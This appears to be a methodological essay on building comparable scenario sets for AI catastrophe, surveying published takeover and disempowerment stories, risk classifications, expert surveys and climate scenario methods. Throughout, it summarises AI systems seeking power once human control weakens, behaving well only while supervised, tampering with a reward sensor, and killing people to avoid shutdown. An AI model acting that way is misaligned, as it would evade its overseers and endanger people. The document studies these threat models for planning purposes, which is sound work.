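# Building a disciplined scenario set for how advanced AI could go badly

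## The scattered stories of AI catastrophe and what a scenario set is

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future could unfold, not a prediction. A scenario set is a small group of scenarios that readers can compare because they share the same variables, which are uncertain features of the world such as how fast a technology advances. Military analysts, oil companies and climate scientists have all planned with scenarios. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have mostly written single stories instead, each with its own author and purpose and none written to fit with the others.

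### The main stories

In the best-known story, a single AI system takes over. Its capabilities rise sharply, it turns out to be misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend), and it uses its lead to gain control that humans cannot take back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) among the conventional accounts of such a rapid takeover.

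Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, opens *What failure looks like* by calling that picture a stereotype that is probably wrong. In the first part of his own story, machine learning makes society very good at pursuing measurable goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, while the things people actually care about gradually become unattainable. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as doing so helps them gain it. Then a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures from which humans cannot recover.

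*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a catastrophe with no single culprit. In this scenario, automated companies form a "production web", trading with one another and outcompeting firms that automate less. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out, and humans die.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work and thought. On this account, as AI replaces both, that dependence ends and people lose their influence. The scenario requires neither a jump in capabilities nor AI systems that plot together.

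In the remaining stories humans do the damage on purpose, or at least by their own decisions. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, wrote several of them out:

- **Deliberate misuse.** Bioweapons made with AI, along with drones and tools for cyberattack, become widely accessible, and terrorists use them. An engineered pandemic is the standard example.
- **Seizure of power by a few.** An alliance of powerful interest groups grows rich on AI-run industries, sways the public with generated propaganda and sells surveillance systems that keep dissent down.
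- **Great-power war.** The United States and China race to build weapons amid tensions over Taiwan and over human-level AI. China invades, and the war does more harm than a nuclear exchange would have done.

### Two close relatives that do not line up

Someone with a budget might reasonably ask which of these stories is worst, or which a given law would prevent. Critch's story and the one by Kulveit and colleagues should be the easiest pair to compare, since in both, competition gradually pushes humans aside and nobody intends the result.

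Critch's story ends in extinction, while the one told by Kulveit and colleagues ends in permanent disempowerment, which could lead to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues divide disempowerment into a relative form, where people stay rich but lose their say over the economy, and an absolute form, where people struggle to meet basic needs. Critch begins with "Someday" and gives only one interval, saying that most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates in the six claims that set out their argument.

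The stories vary just as much in their level of detail. Critch follows one product, a software assistant for managers, from its release until companies abandon ordinary currencies and auditors lose their paper trail. Kulveit and colleagues analyse three whole systems and the feedback between them. One of the three, culture, hardly appears in Critch's story.

The hardest difference to see is in the two stories' assumptions about alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Critch also doubts that aligning individual systems would stop the process. Yet his companies run on opaque objectives that turn out to be misaligned with human survival, so the story leaves open whether the web of companies would still be deadly if every company's software did what its owners wanted. A funder choosing between alignment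 research and rules on competition needs to know that. It is hard to tell whether the two works disagree about the world or describe one process at two levels of detail.

Readers fill such gaps themselves, sometimes wrongly. A commenter on Christiano's post complained that its wording led people to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies, and pointed to a Vox article that took the post's first part to mean human irrelevance rather than extinction.

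Critch tells his story three times, changing whether managers or engineers automate their jobs first and whether the banks fall behind or automate too. The ending is the same each time, which supports his thesis that competitive pressure drives the outcome no matter who carries out each step. The three versions are less useful to a planner, because they vary details that don't affect the ending and hold fixed the strength of the competitive pressure, which a policy might change.

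### Scenarios, forecasts, risk lists and threat models

Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a friend in the film business, suggested calling them "scenarios", as Art Kleiner recounts in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* (2003). Kahn defined them as "hypothetical sequences of events" that draw attention to causes and decision points, and Aligica, in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*, quotes him recommending them for comparing policies systematically. Energy companies took up scenarios next, and Shell took part in its first exercise, led by Kahn, in 1967, according to Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*. The meaning of the term changed as it spread. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, notes that Kahn's scenarios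 were paths out of the present, whereas planners at Shell and General Electric described alternative end states, whatever the route. Climate scientists later combined storylines, the narrative part of a scenario, with numbers from computer models. Techniques multiplied so much that Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeated another writer's verdict of "methodological chaos".

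The clearest definitions come from climate work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), described scenarios as alternative images of how the future might unfold, not predictions or forecasts. The IPCC (2007) uses "forecast" for the outcome an author considers most likely, whereas a scenario has no likelihood attached. It also notes that some studies use "scenario" for a best guess. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists AI 2027, a narrative of dated events, under the subtitle "A research-backed AI scenario forecast", which combines the two terms. Analysts can still estimate the probabilities of scenarios after writing them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one team imagine AI catastrophes in detail and that insurers and risk analysts then estimate how likely and how costly each would be, with each group's results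 informing the other's next round.

A risk list is simpler. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on risks from AI, cites one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues with four headings: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. All four risks could occur in the same world, or none could, so the list doesn't describe a particular world. It also doesn't show which risks would come first or which would make others worse.

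A threat model describes a catastrophe and the immediate path to it. Safety engineers use a similar concept but confusingly call it a risk scenario, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. In the threat model for an engineered pandemic, a group that wants to kill people gets help from an AI system, safeguards fail, and the group releases a pathogen. A scenario describes the world around that chain, including how many developers have such a system and whether governments cooperate. The same threat model can appear in several scenarios and be much easier to block in one than in another.

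### Four tests for a set

The trouble with Critch's story and its neighbour suggests the first requirement, *comparability*, which means that every scenario in a set should take a stated value on every variable. A value is one of the variable's possible alternatives, such as "gradual" or "sharp". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) partly meets this requirement. It describes gradual loss of control on six fixed dimensions. Three have definite entries, which say that the harm is unintentional, involves many agents, and is non-linear. The other three entries read "Variable", so a planner can't use those dimensions to compare this story with another.

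*Internal consistency* fails when a scenario needs two things that would almost never occur together. Christiano notes this risk in his own story, which assumes that AI has spread fairly widely through society before things go wrong. He concedes that this becomes less likely the faster capabilities rise, and he thinks that with a fast enough rise the same basic problems would play out inside one AI laboratory. A scenario with both a very sharp rise and years of broad deployment would need to explain how both could happen.

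A set also needs *coverage* of the serious possibilities. As a cautionary example, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 National Planning Scenarios concerned terrorism, and that the list of capabilities drawn from them was also weighted toward terrorism. AI researchers have some reason to suspect a similar gap. A 2019 survey, which Martin used as his starting point, asked researchers to divide probability among five stories, including both halves of Christiano's, and an "Other" option. The median answer for "Other" was 20%. That figure is uncertain, since respondents rated their confidence in their own estimates at a median of 2 out of 7, but it does suggest that people who knew the standard stories thought they left out a good deal.

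The last test is *relevance to a decision*. Convergence Analysis points to a simple set that does well on this test, the AI company Anthropic's three scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, better safety techniques help developers build beneficial systems. In the intermediate one, those techniques may avert a catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, they fail, and their failure is evidence that could persuade others that the problem can't be solved. The same research has a different use in each scenario, and someone planning that research can act on the difference. The set would not help with a decision if every available option turned out equally well in all three scenarios.

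Coverage and relevance pull against each other. Each added possibility makes a set longer, and few people can weigh a decision against thirty futures.

### When forecasters disagree

In 2024, Convergence Analysis made the case for scenario planning in AI governance. It started from the problem that choosing a strategy seems to require a forecast, but neither AI experts nor trained forecasters supply a dependable one. Experts in a large survey gave widely differing answers, which also changed with the wording of the questions. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, but no past event resembles the arrival of transformative AI. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus found that its predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance, although Convergence Analysis acknowledges a more favorable assessment based on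 other questions. In a long tournament on existential risks, experts and top forecasters argued with each other for months, but their estimates for AI did not converge.

Answers in the 2023 expert survey could differ by decades depending on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, compares two of the survey's questions. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is real, since deployment takes longer than invention, but its size suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. The median for the first question was also 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before.

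Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell, observed that forecasts tend to miss major shifts, which is when people need them most. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that this happens because forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today.

Convergence Analysis therefore recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures. It adds that the better outcome on one variable can depend on another, and considering each variable separately would not show this. Suppose human-level AI could arrive in 5 years or in 20, and aligning it could prove easy or hard. The earlier date might be better if alignment is easy and the technology does great good, even though the later date might look safer when timing is considered alone.

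Likelihood still matters. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then judge which group is more probable. But planners now know which question to ask forecasters. A decision may not depend on the arrival date, in which case the 69 years do not matter.

Another objection is that a story can mislead more than it informs. Christiano himself writes that "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", yet adding detail tends to make a story feel more likely. One commenter on his post worried that readers would remember a single vivid story and take it for the main danger. Critch comes close to encouraging this mistake when he suggests that readers who can easily envision his production web probably do so because they find its market forces realistic. He may be right about those readers,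 but if the objection holds, the ease of imagining a story is poor evidence that it is likely.

A set of contrasting scenarios is the natural remedy, but it is less reliable than one would hope. Millett, after more than 100 scenario projects, reports that teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which often reflect wishful thinking. Kleiner saw this happen at an internet service provider during the dot-com boom. His group produced four futures, three of them very optimistic. In the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. He tried to get his clients to spend more time on Gruel but could not. He writes that the company might still exist if it had prepared for that future by building up cash and spending less.

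## Describing different stories in the same terms

Anyone building a scenario set can start with existing stories. The first step is to reduce each one to a record with the same fields. A missing detail then appears as an empty field, which is harder to overlook than a gap in a good narrative.

### A record with seven fields

*Starting conditions* cover the world before anything goes wrong, such as how many developers there are and which rules apply to them. The *trigger* is the event that sets off the catastrophe, and the *causal steps* lead in order from the trigger to the catastrophe. Another field records *who causes the harm*. The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can't recover, and the *endpoint* is humanity's condition when the story ends. The last field lists *what would have prevented it*.

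The table below fills in the record for two stories. The first is the production web, in the version published in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) two years after Critch's original. The second is a thought experiment popularised by Nick Bostrom, about a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip entries follow the summary in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024).

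| Field | Production web | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Competing technology companies; no strong regulator for algorithms | One superintelligent system; nothing about the world around it |
| Trigger | Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning | Someone gives the system its goal |
| Causal steps | Managers automate their own jobs; fully automated firms outcompete the rest; these firms trade in a loop that needs no human input | The system kills people to avoid being switched off, or uses their bodies as raw material |
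| Who causes the harm | No one in particular | The AI system |
| Point of no return | The firms' facilities become too widespread, secure and necessary to stop | Not given |
| Endpoint | Anything from decades of economic disruption to extinction | Extinction |
| What would have prevented it | Regulatory foresight and coordination; new norms of behaviour for the automated firms | Not given |

Two boxes in the paperclip column are empty. The thought experiment didn't need those entries, since its purpose was to show how a harmless-looking goal could end in disaster. A planner who wants to use the story has to invent them and should label them as invented.

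The production web has an entry in every box, but the one for the point of no return looks doubtful. Critch and Russell write that people find themselves unable to stop the companies, yet in their best case people do organise a shutdown, which causes decades of dislocation and possibly famine. So the point of no return may be when stopping becomes disastrous rather than impossible. This matters for preparation, because food reserves and manual backups would help a great deal if a shutdown is disastrous but very little if it is impossible. The ending has also changed since 2021, when Critch's story ended in extinction, so a record needs to name the version it describes.

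### What earlier classifications recorded

Earlier classifications mostly used fewer fields, chosen to suit a particular reader. For stories in which AI systems take control, three fields are enough to tell the best-known ones apart: whether capabilities jump, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misaligned goals the systems have. Adding competitive pressure as a fourth field brings out an easily missed assumption in slow takeover stories, which need to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years despite the warnings. Fast takeover stories don't need that explanation, but they do need a system capable enough to seize control from a weak starting position.

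DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), written for people choosing alignment research projects, classifies each story by its technical cause and its path to catastrophe. The technical cause can be *specification gaming*, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or both. The path to catastrophe runs through either a misaligned system that seeks power or the interaction of many systems on which people depend. Five of the stories in the review were classified the same way, with both technical causes and a power-seeking system. DeepMind's team concluded that researchers agree more than their arguments suggest.

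That partly results from using only two fields. The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) summarises the stories one by one, and two from the shared cell need quite different plans. In Ajeya Cotra's, one company trains a model that behaves well under supervision, then deploys many copies to do research, and the model seeks power once human control weakens. In the second part of Christiano's, a cascade of failures follows a shock. Making society more resistant to shocks would help against Christiano's cascade but might do little against Cotra's takeover.

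Critch and Russell had regulators in mind as well as engineers, and they classify risks by accountability. Their classification is a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions: whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology and, if so, whether its creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers lead to six types, ranging from diffusion of responsibility, which includes the production web, to weaponisation by states. Every case fits one of the types because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell point out that this alone guarantees very little, since sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

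Their tree doesn't record how a story ends. A second story of the same type is about an algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers reject people with high scores, some of those people turn to theft, and their arrests confirm the predictions. The result is entrenched discrimination, which is a serious harm but far less severe than the end of humanity.

Kasirzadeh sorts catastrophes by how the damage builds up. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. In an *accumulative* one, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She traces both through four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through connected systems, amplification by cascades and feedback loops, and an abrupt change once the damage passes a threshold. In her example, set in 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate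 nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Decisive and accumulative catastrophes can both end suddenly, but they differ in how much has gone wrong before the final event. A coder should record where the trigger falls in the sequence, since it comes near the beginning of a decisive story and near the end of an accumulative one. Preventing the trigger achieves less in an accumulative story, because the society is already fragile and will probably face another trigger soon.

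The widest set of fields comes from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. It defines seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
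- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both are responsible.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent or the interaction of several causes the harm.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a direct chain or involves feedback and cascades.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

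Most of the dimensions come with countermeasures for particular values. Intentional harm calls for checks on customers, for instance, and harm from several interacting agents calls for mapping how they interact. A separate pathway runs from hazard to event to consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Together, the dimensions and the pathway cover most of the seven-field record, but neither includes the point of no return.

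### What specialists thought in 2020

Classifications don't show which stories specialists take seriously. The best-known attempt to find out is the survey mentioned in the previous section, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, although Martin dates it to 2019, and received 75 replies. Respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and they weighed five stories of how it happened, which were a hostile superintelligence, the two parts of Christiano's story, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

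The median estimates for the five stories all lay between 10% and 12.5%. Individual answers varied far more. Every story had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or higher, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the stories. The superintelligence story had received by far the most scrutiny, yet 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that this may be only because other stories had come to seem more likely. They also concede that the options were not cleanly separate.

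These answers date from before ChatGPT, and most of the stories that respondents had in mind under "other" had never appeared in public. Martin, who had access to the descriptions, found several recurring themes, including fragile automated infrastructure and the slow erosion of values and institutions. Other writers, including Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues, have since developed similar stories.

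In a larger and more recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, with a chance to read one another's reasons and revise. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, if organisations and governments carry on as they are. These results can't serve as an update to the earlier exercise, because "catastrophic" here can mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, far short of an existential catastrophe, and because the items are risks rather than stories. Competitive dynamics, for example, help to cause the harm in several of the stories above.

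### Five stories on five variables

Full records are too long for comparing many stories at once, so the next step is to code each story on a few variables (five in this example).

*Capability gain* is sharp if AI improves much faster than past progress would suggest, and gradual otherwise. *Alignment* is adequate if the strongest systems do what the people operating them intend. *Leading developers* can be one or several. *Source of harm* can be AI systems pursuing their own goals, people using AI deliberately, or no single actor. The last variable is whether *binding international limits* restrict the most capable systems.

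The source of harm variable resembles the four areas of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025): misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. To keep the example small, the variable has no value for mistakes, so a story in which one operator's plain error causes the disaster wouldn't fit.

In the table, a dagger marks a value that the coder inferred because the story doesn't state it.

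| Story | Capability gain | Alignment | Leading developers | Source of harm | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | sharp | inadequate | one† | AI systems pursuing their own goals | no† |
| Influence-seeking systems (Christiano, part two) | gradual | inadequate | several† | AI systems pursuing their own goals | no† |
| Production web | gradual | inadequate | several | no single actor | no |
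| Gradual disempowerment | gradual | either | several† | no single actor | no† |
| Engineered pandemic | gradual† | adequate | several† | people using AI deliberately | no† |

The production web and gradual disempowerment are near duplicates. Gradual disempowerment, the story by Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't depend on misalignment, so its alignment could be coded as either "adequate" or "inadequate". If it is coded "inadequate", its row is identical to the production web's, and a set has little use for both. The "adequate" version adds a world in which alignment research succeeds and people lose control anyway. The example therefore uses that version from here on, so the two stories differ on the point that mattered to the funder in the previous section.

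Four of the five stories also take place in a world with gradual progress, several developers and no binding limits. They feel varied because the harm has different sources, but a plan that relied on having several developers would pass the test in all four.

The most striking gap is in the last column. None of the five stories has binding international limits, so half of the possible combinations have no story. A government considering a treaty could learn from these stories what might happen without one, but not how a treaty might fail. The closest story in the literature is one of Martin's variants of totalitarianism, in which surveillance that really is needed to stop rogue actors gradually expands beyond its purpose, but it is more about enforcement than an agreement between states.

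Other combinations missing from the table do appear in the literature. None of the five stories combines a sharp gain with several developers, but Critch's "flash economy" does, in a story in which several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth between them. No row has a single developer whose well-behaved systems help it take power, but Martin covers a similar case, in which a group gains a large lead in AI and imposes its values on everyone else. A gap in the table is therefore a reason to search for an existing story before writing a new one. Some gaps will turn out to be combinations that could hardly occur, and a later step deals with those.

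DeepMind's review also had gaps. Its two empty cells were both for catastrophes that arise from many systems interacting and involve goal misgeneralisation. The team invited others to fill them, but admitted it had analysed that path very little.

### Where coding breaks down

Nine of the 25 entries in the table carry a dagger, and four of those are in the column for international limits, which weakens the finding about treaties. Only the production web directly supports its "no", since Critch and Russell name people's failure to agree on when to slow down as one cause of the disaster. The other stories don't discuss the matter, and a coder who left those boxes blank would report that the literature leaves treaties out, rather than that it assumes there are none. Either way, someone has to write the missing stories.

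An empty box can mean several things. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023), a table of risk stories that readers can help to correct, uses a question mark where an author gives no information. It has separate entries for authors who are "agnostic" about a variable and for variables that are irrelevant to the story. This distinction is worth copying because "either" in the row for gradual disempowerment is a substantive claim by Kulveit and colleagues, which a question mark would have hidden. But the cheat sheet also uses the question mark for information that its compiler hasn't found yet, which should have its own mark.

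Careful coders can also read the same story differently. In one story from DeepMind's review, by Cohen and colleagues, an AI system is rewarded for keeping a room at a set temperature. It learns that the reward depends on the sensor's reading, and tampers with the sensor. DeepMind's team classed this as specification gaming, while the compiler of the cheat sheet thinks it is closer to goal misgeneralisation. DeepMind's definitions don't obviously settle the matter, because the summary of the story leaves out when the tampering began. If the sensor worked properly throughout training, the feedback was good and the system learned the wrong goal from it, which fits goal misgeneralisation. If the tampering began during training, the feedback itself rewarded bad behaviour, which fits specification gaming.

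How a story is coded sometimes depends on the coder's purpose. The first part of Christiano's story is ambiguous about whether the AI systems seek power, and his later comments suggest that he thought they did. *Threat Model Literature Review* nevertheless codes the story as one without power-seeking, partly because many readers understand it that way and partly because this reading makes it most different from the other stories. That is sensible for getting a varied set of stories but poor for counting how many authors worry about power-seeking, so anyone who reuses the coding needs to know which aim it served.

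Coders who agree on what a story says can still disagree about where one value ends and the next begins. In the production web, software and robots become able to do almost any human job "within a few years" of the first management assistants. The table codes this as gradual because the story contains no sudden jump, but a coder who expected such a change to take half a century could reasonably call it sharp. Agreeing on a numerical threshold before coding starts would settle the case.

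*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", which it defines as harm falling mainly on those directly involved in the activity. A second coder would probably have questioned this entry, because the victims of a released pathogen are mostly bystanders. Two people coding independently and recording the sentence that supports each entry would catch many such cases, and their remaining disagreements would show which variables need better definitions.

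Overlapping categories are harder to repair. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from published frameworks, codes each risk by who causes it and whether they mean to, which gives nine combinations. For disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 68% of the entries fall into a single combination. For risks from several interacting AI systems, the entries are spread over eight combinations, none of which holds more than 32%. Either researchers are confused about such risks or the risks have mixed causes. Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 suggests mixed causes, because it includes hijacked devices, mass unemployment and small laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. On the running example's variables, the story's source of harm would be "no single actor", and that label would hide the engineered pandemic.

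Saeri, Graham and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between two of their 24 risks. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under weapons and cyberattacks or under dangerous capabilities, so adding the two probabilities would count some catastrophes twice.

One remedy is to decide which story takes precedence when a case fits more than one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to count the first part of Christiano's story only if neither its second part nor the superintelligence story also occurred. They also told them not to count a case as misuse if it was part of a war brought about by AI. This prevents double counting, but it also lowers the probabilities given to the stories with the lowest precedence. A respondent who believed that badly chosen goals usually end in a takeover would have given the first part a low probability while thinking its mechanism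 very common.

Critch and Russell's decision tree has a fixed order of questions, which builds in precedence, but it still classifies the engineered pandemic oddly. The questions are about the AI system's creators. On a literal reading, an attack by terrorists who misuse a company's product doesn't belong under criminal weaponisation, because the company never intended harm. It would go under one of the types for unexpected or tolerated harm, depending on what the company had foreseen. That might suit a regulator interested in the company's liability, but police trying to stop the attack would look for the case under crime.

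## Choosing what the scenarios should vary

The five variables in the running example came from existing stories, so they reflect what interested the stories' writers. A planner can instead start from the decisions the set should inform and ask which variables affect them. Climate researchers began working this way when they replaced the scenarios the IPCC published in 2000.

### How climate researchers separated society from emissions

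The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) varied whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and whether it favours economic growth or the environment. The four combinations became storylines named A1, A2, B1 and B2. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios, according to the IPCC's summary for policymakers, *Emissions Scenarios* (2000). In A2, for example, regions rely on themselves, technology advances slowly and the world's population reaches 15 billion by 2100.

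Each scenario combined a society with the emissions it produced. This made it harder to compare the harm the same warming would do in a rich world and in a poor one, because switching storylines changed the warming as well as the society.

The two variables also narrowed the range of emissions surprisingly little. The modellers split A1, which describes very rapid economic growth, into versions that range from heavy use of fossil fuels to very little. Small early differences between such versions can grow large by 2100. A reader who knew which of the four storylines the world was following still didn't know its emissions, which were the reason for building the scenarios.

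The framework that replaced SRES keeps the parts separate. Each of the four original Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) specifies a warming influence in 2100. A Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP) is a storyline about society, with figures for population and economic growth but none for emissions. Policy assumptions connect the two by describing the measures that would bring a given society's emissions into line with a given RCP.

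Researchers arrange the SSPs and RCPs in a grid so that they can change one while holding the other fixed. Changing the warming shows what climate change does to a given society, and changing the society shows which societies cope better with a given amount of warming.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the newest scenarios for climate models in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and found that very different societies can produce similar emissions. In SSP3, nationalism and regional conflict block climate policy, while SSP5 has fast growth and rapid technological change, yet high-emission versions of the two had similar emissions. Researchers can therefore use climate results based on one society in studies of another. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (2020) concluded that researchers had adopted the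 framework widely and that it largely met their immediate needs, with some mixed successes.

### Working backwards from the decision

The two broad tasks of climate policy are cutting emissions (mitigation) and living with the warming that still happens (adaptation), so the SSPs are organized by how hard each task would be for a given society. Their designers drew the two difficulties as axes, marked out five regions, and looked for combinations of population, growth, technology and institutions that would place a society in each region.

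| Pathway | Society | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable development | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Rivalry between regions | High | High |
| SSP4 | Deep inequality | Low | High |
| SSP5 | Rapid growth based on fossil fuels | High | Low |

Mitigation is hard for a society that would emit a lot without climate policy, or that lacks the technology, money or institutions to cut its emissions. Adaptation is hard if many people live in exposed places such as low coasts, if poor housing makes them vulnerable, or if weak health systems and markets leave them little help. The axes leave out warming itself and the strictness of any climate target, because the other parts of the framework cover those.

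SSP4 and SSP5 are worth including because a plan that assumed the two difficulties always matched would go wrong in them. The difficulties could well rise and fall together, as they do in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3, because education and good institutions help with both tasks. But the tasks also depend on different things. A disaster relief agency, for example, helps people adapt but does almost nothing to cut emissions.

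SRES had started from big uncertainties about society and worked forwards to whatever emissions followed. Working backwards ensures that the set covers the differences that matter to a decision, and gives its designers something to check at the end. They still have to work forwards to explain how a particular population and economy would lead to the intended difficulties. The answer also isn't unique, because many different societies fit in each region and the framework uses one as an example.

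### Two axes for AI catastrophe

For AI, the two axes could be how hard a catastrophe is to prevent and how hard it is to contain once it starts. Prevention is hard when nobody knows how to align powerful systems, or when so many groups have them that one is bound to be careless. Containment is hard when damage spreads quickly, or when essential services can't run without the AI systems that are failing.

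The mixed cases are again the most informative. In a world with many careless developers but good disease surveillance and manual backups for the power grid, harmful incidents would be common but mostly limited. If instead one careful company supplied the software that runs the banks, hospitals and grids of most countries, failures would be rare, but a single one could be ruinous. A government that could afford either inspections of developers or manual backups, but not both, should probably choose inspections in the first case and backups in the second.

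The running example covers these axes unevenly. Alignment, the number of leading developers and binding limits mostly concern prevention. A sharp capability gain makes both tasks harder, and the source of harm helps indicate which defences might work. No variable records how far society depends on AI or whether people could still switch it off, which is what made the production web's point of no return so hard to fill in. A full set would need such a variable. The example omits it only to keep the number of combinations small enough to work through by hand.

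The climate framework doesn't transfer completely to AI. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so Van Vuuren and colleagues can assume that climate models don't need data on which country emitted it. The danger from an AI system depends a good deal on who built it and how. One secretive company and ten competing ones might reach the same level of capability but leave the world in very different positions, so AI researchers can't pair capabilities with societies as freely as climate researchers pair levels of warming with societies.

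Another difficulty is deciding whether a storyline should include the harm itself. The SSPs leave out the effects of climate change on society, because impact researchers add those later and would otherwise count them twice. An AI storyline could leave out the catastrophe in the same way, and a planner could then add a threat model, such as the one for an engineered pandemic. This works when the catastrophe is a distinct event, but in gradual disempowerment the catastrophe is society's growing reliance on AI, and a storyline without that would contain little.

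### Keeping policy out of the storylines

The SSPs also leave out new climate policies. SRES had done the same because its terms of reference required it, although the IPCC notes that its storylines did include other environmental policies. The main benefit is that each storyline can serve as a baseline, a reference scenario against which to measure a policy's effect. If a storyline already contains a carbon tax, nobody can use it to measure what a carbon tax achieves. An AI storyline without new AI rules would provide the same kind of baseline. One government could add a licensing scheme to it and another a treaty, and they could compare the results.

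This approach makes the storylines less realistic. A society that neither suffers from climate change nor responds to it may not be plausible, and the designers of the SSPs accepted this because they meant the SSPs as ingredients for scenarios. An AI storyline of this kind would show governments doing nothing about serious accidents for years. Readers who saw it on its own could easily mistake it for a forecast.

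It is also hard to say which policies count. Competition law, military spending and export controls all affect AI development, whether or not anyone intended them as AI policy. In a scenario about a race between states, government actions are a large part of what goes wrong, so leaving out policy would remove most of the story.

Van Vuuren and colleagues compromise by having their Medium scenario keep the climate policies governments had in place in 2025 and ignore pledges with no measures behind them, so it can serve as a baseline for judging new policies. In their High scenario, governments weaken or abandon existing policies, and Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. An AI set could similarly include one scenario that keeps the rules in force on a stated date and another in which those rules collapse.

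Whether a policy belongs in the storylines also depends on who will use them. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change what another has to take as given. A foundation that funds alignment research can't sign a treaty, so it should treat binding international limits as an uncertainty to prepare for. For a government negotiating that treaty, the limits are one of the options it is using the scenarios to test, so they should stay out of the storylines. The running example takes the foundation's point of view.

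### Sets with one axis

Many AI scenario sets vary only how fast the technology improves. For example, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) presents economic policymakers with three scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In the first, AGI does not arrive and business continues as usual. It arrives within 20 years in the second and within five in the third. In an economic model of these scenarios, wages rise at first in all three, but in the last two they collapse as AGI approaches, while output grows much faster.

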